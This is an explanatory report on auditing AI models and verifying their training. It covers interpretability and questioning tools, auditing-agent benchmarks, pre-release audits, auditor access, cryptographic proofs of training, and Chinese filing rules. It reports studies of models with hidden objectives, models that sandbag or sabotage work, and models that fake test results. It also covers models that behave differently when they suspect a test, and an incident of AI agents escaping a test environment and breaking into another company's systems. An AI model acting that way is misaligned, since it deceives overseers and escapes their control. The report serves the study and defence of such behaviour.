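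On models that gave hints about a secret word but refused to say it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. On models that followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the earlier method 52 percent. The oracle was still wrong about the secret word in nearly four cases out of five, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to ask several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree. That doesn't help if the oracle consistently misses something, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

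### Where questioning did better

The original experiment used one model, and human auditors can't repeat it once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent, partly because single agents tended to stick to their first guess. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, as it apparently did for the human teams.

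Later tests were less favorable to internal methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in a total of 56 models. An agent investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
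|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

On one group of relatively easy-to-audit models, tools for reading or adjusting internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models whose secrets were hardest to uncover, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

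Part of the problem was that the agent didn't make good use of the evidence. For one model, which wrote code that faked the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. On a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, by contrast, the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, and an activation oracle raised them to 14. Two of the question-based tools did slightly better, with 15.

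In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found much the same with three kinds of secret-keeping models. Choosing the first words of the model's answer exposed the secret over 90 percent of the time for two of the three kinds. Reading the models' internal activity also helped, but less.

One likely reason internal methods mattered more in the original experiment is that many AuditBench behaviors are visible in conversation, so an auditor who asks enough varied questions will find them. The original model's habits were visible too, but each was trivial on its own. To find the objective, auditors had to discover what chocolate and decimal places had in common, and that explanation was in the training documents.

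Questioning is also weaker against a model that deliberately performs badly. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors could not reliably tell models that hid their abilities from models that lacked them. Fine-tuning the models on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Some internal methods looked promising after the researchers had revealed which models were which, but the researchers note that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that information.

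### Audits before release

Anthropic has used such methods on its own models since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model's system card, the developer's published report on its testing, describes two problems that auditors found in early versions and traced to training. One version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because staff had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset. Another sometimes treated details of a fictional scenario as real. The scenario came from a published experiment on misaligned AI whose transcripts had ended up in the pretraining data. Outsiders could have observed both problems but could not have confirmed the causes without the training records.

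The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, shows what internal methods can add. The model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13 percent of the automated audit's conversations, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only because it recognized the tests. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often.

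OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 relies more on the model's chain of thought. A monitoring system read this text in conversations representative of ChatGPT use and flagged 2.1 percent of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for the earlier model o3. Because the chain of thought can be incomplete, these figures are better for comparing models than for measuring how often they deceive.

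In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure in a blind experiment to see how much such an audit would miss. They trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur, but he also had some suspicions about the harmless models.

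The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report and scores. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, including one in which the model wrote of its "hidden goal" of sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The test was also easy, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

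A model that recognizes a test could pass it by behaving well only while being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often an audit conversation could pass for a real one. Giving the auditing agent real system instructions, tools and code raised the figure from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the unrealistic tests had led auditors to miss cheating. Only the developer has most of these materials, so an outside auditor would have to ask for them.

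### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published a year before the blind experiment, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access and distinguished several levels of it.

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens |
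| White-box | Weights, internal activity, slopes, and the ability to fine-tune |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, details of deployment, results of internal tests |

They argue that no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 2,100 ordinary conversations has only about a 19 percent chance of finding it. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities return. A developer that knows which questions an auditor will ask can fix those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

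Outside-the-box access gives auditors records of a model's development, which can reveal shortcuts, show how the developer responded to its own test results, and connect a problem to a decision someone made.

Companies have argued the opposite. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. However, the best "black-box" tools in AuditBench had the model continue raw text or write the user's turn, which auditors with the weights can always do but commercial interfaces often don't allow. The benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence against giving auditors the model than against relying on today's interpretability tools.

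Cen and Alur (2024) give a more moderate reply in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider black-box access the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Whether an audit needs more depends on its purpose, and Goyal and colleagues have measured this for three tasks. When auditors estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups, they gained more from extra queries and computing power than from access to its internals. That makes sense, since the gap between groups is a difference in the classifier's outputs. New York's hiring audits have many weaknesses, but lack of access to the model's internals is probably not the main one.

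The second task was to detect a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. For the third task, detecting lies, 100 conversations with access to one internal layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor and a company could therefore sometimes agree on limited access plus more queries, instead of arguing over full access or none.

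Security is the strongest objection to sharing weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work without taking a copy. A company could let them run their own analyses through a special interface, or have them work at its offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and legal penalties. But no one has yet worked out how to design an interface that permits thorough analysis without letting someone reconstruct the weights, and on-site work is expensive.

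Working on the company's premises can also make auditors less independent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. For this to work, the auditors also need to be able to choose their own questions and publish unwelcome answers.

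### Planted objectives and natural ones

Nearly all the success rates above come from tests on flaws that researchers planted on purpose, which probably makes some audits too easy. The auditors know, or at least strongly suspect, that there is a flaw to find, and it can be described in a short sentence. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in a model's activity, even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in a first version of their study, where internal methods worked unrealistically well, and they had to retrain two kinds of models with ten times as much unrelated conversation.

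The search of the training data had a similar advantage. It worked because the researchers had written documents describing the reward models' flaws. If an objective arises as indirectly as the preference for owls did, or over months of reinforcement learning, an auditor might search the entire dataset without finding a document that states it. The auditor could still use the records to see what the developer rewarded and to experiment with the training, but such experiments are slower than a text search.

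In other respects, planted objectives may be harder to find than natural flaws. Marks and colleagues wanted their model's objective to stay hidden, whereas users can often see ordinary flaws, such as a chatbot's flattery. Planting a behavior can also damage a model in ways that interfere with the auditor's tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 small models with the logit lens, which translates activity from the middle of a model into the words it would predict at that point. The lens revealed more of the planted behavior in models that had kept more of their general ability. In a second set of 163 models with medical biases, the pattern depended on the bias. The lens revealed more of a bias about patients' race in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of a bias about gender in models that had kept more conversational ability.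 Auditors therefore can't predict their success rate on natural flaws by simply adjusting their rate on planted ones up or down.

The value of the training record is easier to judge. A good auditor with only the finished model could have reported that it put chocolate in recipes and decimals in whole numbers, and might have guessed at a common cause. With the record, the auditor could find the documents the model had learned this from and ask who wrote them. This works only if the record is genuine, and an auditor can't tell just by reading a developer's dataset whether the model was trained on it.

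## Proving that a model was trained as its developer says

A developer that trained a model on stolen or dangerous text could give auditors a clean dataset instead. The teams that looked for the hidden objective didn't face this risk, because the people who ran the experiment supplied the data. Real auditors do face it, and researchers have proposed several ways to prove that a particular training run produced a particular set of weights. The basic tools come from cryptography, and legal scholars and computer scientists first proposed using them on much simpler software.

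### One rule for everyone

Publishing source code does not show that anyone used it. Outsiders have this problem with X's feed, and *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes it in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants permanent residence to 50,000 immigrants a year. A computer puts the applicants in random order. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and programming errors led to incorrect initial results in the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year. Publishing the program would not rule out rigging, because it apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. A second run would produce different winners, so an official could keep running it until a favored applicant won.

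Kroll and colleagues want automated decision systems to have "procedural regularity", which means that an agency applies the same rule to everyone, fixes the rule before it knows whom it will affect, can reproduce each decision, and has no control over any random choices. Two cryptographic tools let outsiders check most of these conditions even if the rule stays secret.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency computes a short string from a file and a secret key, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the file from the string. If the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string. Finding a different file that also matches is practically impossible.

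A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about sealed information is true without revealing the information. The agency commits to its rule, an applicant's data and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. If every applicant's proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, the agency used the same rule for all of them. For the lottery, Kroll and colleagues would also derive the random order from a seed that combines a public drawing with a number the agency committed to earlier.

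Such a system would have helped CK, because the information she received contradicted the refusal. D&B could have proved which score its formula gave her without revealing the formula, but she would still have needed an explanation she could understand.

The proof does not show that the inputs are genuine, so a lottery operator could add invented applicants. It also does not show that the rule is lawful or sensible, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from society and not from the code. A hospital could have proved that it applied the cost-predicting software identically to every patient, but Black patients would still have had to be sicker to get the same score.

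Kroll and colleagues concede that their tools cannot directly verify a rule that a machine learned from data, since no designer fixed that rule. But the training procedure is a fixed rule. If the developer commits to the training code, the data and the finished weights, a proof that the code and data produce those weights would establish where the model came from. The obstacle is the amount of computation such a proof needs, since a large training run may take months, while a lottery is a short program.

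### Replaying parts of a run

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a regulator that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replaying only parts of the run. The method was meant to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to check work that a developer had outsourced.

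During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, in what order and with what settings. The verifier then picks some of these segments, starts from the checkpoint before each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log compactly:

$$d\big(W_{i+1},\; g(W_i, x_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

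Here $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ are successive checkpoints, $x_i$ is the data used between them, $g$ is the declared training procedure, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

Suppose a log has 1,000 segments, 5 of them are false, and the verifier replays 100 chosen at random. To escape, all 5 must be among the 900 that the verifier skips. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

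$$1 - \frac{900}{1000}\cdot\frac{899}{999}\cdot\frac{898}{998}\cdot\frac{897}{997}\cdot\frac{896}{996} \approx 0.41$$

or about 41 percent, at a tenth of the cost of the original training. A 95 percent chance would take 450 replays. If 50 segments were false, however, 100 replays would catch at least one more than 99 percent of the time. Random replay is thus good at detecting widespread cheating and poor at detecting a small change. A 41 percent risk may still deter a developer if the penalty is heavy. The developer must also commit to the log before learning which segments the verifier will pick, or it could prepare just those.

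The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, which can finish in a different order from run to run, and a different chip may split the sum differently. The small discrepancies accumulate over thousands of steps, so a replay rarely ends at exactly the same weights, even if the developer described the training truthfully.

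A common measure of error divides the discrepancy by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If a segment moved two weights from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$ and the replay ends at $(3.03, 4.04)$, the discrepancy is 0.05 and the distance is about 5, so the error is 1 percent. The verifier has to choose a limit high enough to accept honest developers but low enough to reject false logs. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints may fall within the same limit.

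Developers can instead force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this adds an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia chips. A verifier using a different type of chip would still have to allow for some difference between its results and the developer's.

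The verifier in Jia and colleagues' scheme sees the data and the weights, so the developer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. The verifier has to assume that forging a training log takes at least as much computing as honest training. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could spoof early versions of the scheme. Even if forgery does take that much computing, this would deter a model thief more than a developer with something to hide, who might be willing to use more computing on a forgery than the training took.

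### Checking which data a developer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a harder goal, a "proof-of-training-data" that holds up against a developer with any realistic amount of resources.

The developer first computes a short string from its entire dataset and a random number, then uses it as the seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would change the seed, and therefore the initial weights and the order. The developer can't easily substitute another dataset afterward, because the checkpoints wouldn't match the new seed.

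The verifier then uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. For a passage $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the test computes

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

This number normally peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the passage, then declines as training continues. If the developer claims to have used a passage at a certain point but the number doesn't peak there, the claim may be false. The verifier can run this test on a small sample from every segment and replay only the suspicious segments, since replaying takes a lot of compute.

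Testing 1 percent of the data adds about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, not counting any replays. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for their main experiments and also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The memorization test can reveal that declared data are missing, but it can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Replay can find undeclared data, but is likely to miss a modest amount confined to a few segments. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix in advance the data that the model generates during training.

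### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the best result so far for ordinary language-model training. Its method moves most of the work from the verifier to the developer. A monitoring program runs alongside the training and adds a signed entry to a log at every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. It also depends on the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite one without breaking the chain. The program immediately replays a random 1 percent of the updates on the developer's own chips. A verifier can later check the log on a single ordinary processor, without retraining anything.

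If undeclared data affect $k$ updates and each update has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, the program detects at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^k$. That is 63 percent for 100 updates and over 99 percent for 500. In tests with a model of 100 million weights, detection rates closely matched the theory, including for added data, which the memorization test misses.

The largest model tested had 2.02 billion weights. Keeping the log made its training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. But the test used two chips and 100 million tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 190 times as many weights and used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone.

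The verifier has to trust the monitoring program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't copy its secret keys or change the program without being detected. They call this an engineering assumption, and a company with a lot to hide would have a strong incentive to try to get around these protections. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but they used the disguised program instead because it makes training faster.

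### Proving every step without showing the data

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer or a chip maker.

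The proof can be much easier to check than to produce because of random challenges. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\10&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks random numbers, say $(3,7)$, and multiplies them by the second matrix, which gives $(6,10)$. Multiplying that result by the first matrix gives $(26,58)$. Multiplying $(3,7)$ by the claimed product gives $(26,65)$ instead, so the claim is false, and the 5 in the claimed product should be a 4. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in the 1970s. Proof systems for neural networks use related but more elaborate methods and combine them with commitments,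 so that the verifier never sees the matrices.

Producing the proof takes the most computing resources, because the developer has to translate the training into whole-number arithmetic and account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). A chip can do this only by processing one layer at a time.

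The first practical protocols, from Sanjam Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled models about as simple as logistic regression, which has one weight per input. The table compares three later systems: Kaizen (2024), VeriLoRA (2026), and the system in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of full training | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per step |
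| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion weights | About 4 minutes per step, plus time for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on text the auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take one chip 29 days, and pretraining runs are far larger.

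zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test, not how the model was trained, although its name stands for a proof of training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This stops the developer from adjusting the model to the test or substituting another one, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training. But it is a tool for model governance, and two models with very different training histories could get the same score.

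Proofs of training may become useful sooner for the kind of decision that affected CK. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-training protocol for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and works particularly well on data in tables.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs are possible for the largest language models too. They point out that existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the chips did. In their design, the developer commits to the data, initial weights and training procedure before training, then to intermediate results during it. A separate device records the traffic between the computers so that the developer can't invent a training run. The auditor picks parts of the calculation at random, and the developer proves them correct. The same records could show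 whether a run stayed below a legal limit on computing power, something regulators now learn only from developers.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working version could be ready about three years after their June 2026 paper. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more cautious and favors replaying randomly chosen parts of a run in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature.

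### Letting the chip vouch for the run

Secure hardware avoids most of the extra calculation. A chip with a trusted execution environment runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program. This process is called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends it from ordinary processors to AI chips.

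For training, the chip's key can certify a second key, used to sign all the code and data loaded later. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that developers could soon share these signed records with auditors, who would check by hand that the training run followed the rules.

The method doesn't limit the size of the model, because the chip certifies the calculation instead of producing a mathematical proof of it. The overhead depends on the equipment, and training on many chips adds to it because they must encrypt the updates they constantly exchange. Most secure hardware in use is built into ordinary processors, which are too slow to train a large model. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure processor therefore keeps the model and the random seed, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected AI chip, and rechecks a random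 sample of the results.

Attestation depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. If someone extracts a signing key or the chip has a flaw, the signatures can't be trusted. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its chips withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and a developer that runs its own data center could tamper with its chips unobserved. Attestation is more convincing when a third party runs the data center, although the verifier then has to trust that party too. For an agreement between rival countries, it may also matter that only a few companies make these chips.

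### What a verified run leaves open

Suppose Cloud and colleagues had published a flawless proof of how they trained the student model that picked up a preference for owls. It would establish the starting weights, the lists of numbers and the procedure they used, but nobody could tell from it that the model had this preference, let alone why. A developer can follow its declared procedure exactly, and others can replay the run, without anyone understanding the resulting model.

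A proof is more useful when the question is about the training procedure, such as whether a developer filtered biological threats out of its training data. Under Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the developer could prove that a public filter flags less than a certain share of its data, without publishing the data. The proof's usefulness depends on whether the filter flags the right material, which someone has to judge.

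Verification also complements audits of finished models, because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test of a finished model can find certain planted flaws. A verified run would rule out secret changes outside the declared procedure, but not a flaw hidden in the declared code or data, so auditors would still have to examine both.

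Finally, the company has to use the model whose training it proved, not a later version. A rejected applicant would therefore need a second proof, showing that the committed weights produced the decision. Progress on this second kind of proof has been faster. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system from 2026 that handles 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights. A bank may therefore be able to prove which model assessed an applicant well before it can prove how that model was trained.

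## Chinese and EU rules for algorithms and for models

A growing number of laws require developers to describe how they trained a model, though few developers have to prove it. The required description depends on what the law regulates. China first regulated recommendation algorithms and later added generative AI services. The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for the systems that companies build with AI.

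### China's algorithm filing

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover software that generates content, personalizes it, ranks it, filters search results or makes dispatching decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law-firm overview of Chinese AI regulation by Xie, Ren and Zhou. Companies must explain the basic logic of their algorithms to users and let them switch off personalized recommendations.

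Providers have to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, only if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability". Pan's 2024 guide for practitioners, *“算”无遗“策”*, takes the meaning of this phrase from a 2018 regulation, which covers services such as forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and livestreams, as well as any other service that lets the public voice opinions or could mobilize people. In 2023, further rules extended the duty to "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, voices, faces or video.

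A provider has ten working days after launch to file. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The public sees a short description of the algorithm's principle, mechanism, use and purpose. The regulator had published 303 such entries by the end of 2023 (Zhang, Yan and Zhang, 2024, *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*). The regulator lists deep-synthesis algorithms separately, and those now number in the thousands.

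A company could complete the algorithm filing without telling the regulator what data its algorithm had learned from. In *算法透明层次论* (2023), the legal scholar An Jincheng describes registering with the filing system in December 2022. The fields for the provider and for basic information were compulsory, but those for the model, the training data and the data's sources were marked "optional".

### The filing for generative AI services

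The second filing comes from China's July 2023 interim measures on generative AI. A company that offers the public a chatbot or image generator with the same "public opinion attributes" has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, the company can't launch the product until the regulator has accepted the generative AI filing, so this filing works much more like a license.

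The measures regulate training as well as the service. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. The final version requires them only to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, whereas an early draft would have made them guarantee that the data was true and accurate. During an inspection, providers must explain where their training data came from, how much there was, how people labeled it and how the algorithm works.

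| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Recommendation rules of 2022, extended to deep synthesis in 2023 | Interim measures of 2023 |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch, in practice |
| What the regulator receives | Type of algorithm, self-assessment and a public description; details of the model and data were optional in December 2022 | Security assessment, labeling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions |
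| What the public sees | A short description of the algorithm | Names of the service and the company, and a filing number |

China had 748 generative AI filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 filings added in September and October include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

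An application that only calls a filed model through an interface has an easier route, which is to register with a local office. By the same date, 955 had done so. Every such application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. A Chinese user who gets bad advice from a small company's chatbot should therefore be able to look up whose model it runs on, while an American user may have no way to find out.

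National Business Daily's *互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026) reports that companies have submitted both kinds of filing through one website since November 9, 2026. The duties behind the two filings remain separate.

Neither filing would help a rejected job applicant much. The interim measures don't apply to tools that companies don't offer to the public, such as an employer's private resume screener. The applicant would have to rely on Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. According to An, that article is too general to settle what the explanation must contain.

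### Counting bad documents and bad answers

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the security assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It covers 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other four are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

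| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| A data source, before collecting from it and again afterward | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| The whole training set, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The whole training set, checked by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
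| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The first three checks concern training and the last three concern the finished service, so this filing covers both. The final check rules out models that would pass the refusal test by refusing everything.

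A sample of 4,000 items gives quite a good estimate of how much of a large dataset is unacceptable. The dataset passes if the reviewers reject no more than 160 items. If 3 percent of the data is bad, they should find about 120 bad items, and the dataset will almost certainly pass. If 5 percent is bad, they should find about 200, and the dataset will pass about twice in 1,000 attempts.

The same sample is very unlikely to catch a small amount of planted text. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that 250 malicious documents could make language models with up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. If a dataset of 100 million documents contained those 250, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Rejecting one document wouldn't fail the dataset either, because the limit is 160 rejections. The lists of numbers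 that made a model favor owls would have passed with no rejections.

Pass rates also don't measure severity. A rude joke and instructions for making a weapon each count as one unacceptable answer. In *通用模型的伦理与治理*, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) make a similar objection to Perspective API, a tool developers have used to remove toxic text from training data. Its score estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, not how much harm the comment would do.

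Companies could make the test easy because they write their own question banks, but the regulator doesn't rely on those alone. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were running their own tests on companies' models, using large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects. The regulator can itself be a black box to the companies it examines. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had spent months guessing and adjusting.

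The tests apply to the service as users encounter it, including any keyword filter around the model. A company can therefore pass by blocking a question before it reaches the model, but anyone who downloads the weights will get the model without that filter. The standard also requires companies to assess a service again after an important update, which is sensible because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can change a model substantially.

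The authorities do act against AI products that break the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals cover many kinds of violation, so it is unclear from them how many companies had failed to file or had filed false information.

### Whether transparency is feasible

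Chinese legal scholars were arguing about algorithmic transparency before either filing existed. Shen Weiwei's *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019) called it usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen defines it narrowly, as a duty to disclose such things as source code, inputs and outputs in advance.

The argument against feasibility is that disclosure often conflicts with something more important. If an airport published the program that picks passengers for extra searches, terrorists could work out how to avoid being picked. Google originally published the principles behind its search ranking, and websites exploited them to push worthless pages to the top. Credit and medical software contain private data and trade secrets. Shen accepts that these objections don't apply everywhere. The code of a voting machine, for example, could be public, because voters can't change the result by knowing how it counts.

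The argument against necessity is that people may learn little from what a company discloses. Judges can't read code, complex systems interact in unexpected ways, and a company can bury the important part under thousands of irrelevant files. Even experts overlook flaws, as they did with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used security software that went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. Shen also points out that a defendant who has read a published rule still can't tell whether the court's software applied it in his case, the problem Kroll and colleagues wanted to solve with cryptographic proofs.

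Shen therefore prefers to hold companies accountable afterward, and cites principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, published in 2017. Under one of them, an institution should be held responsible for decisions made with an algorithm even if it can't explain how the algorithm produced them. This principle addresses the complaint about responsibility well, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again.

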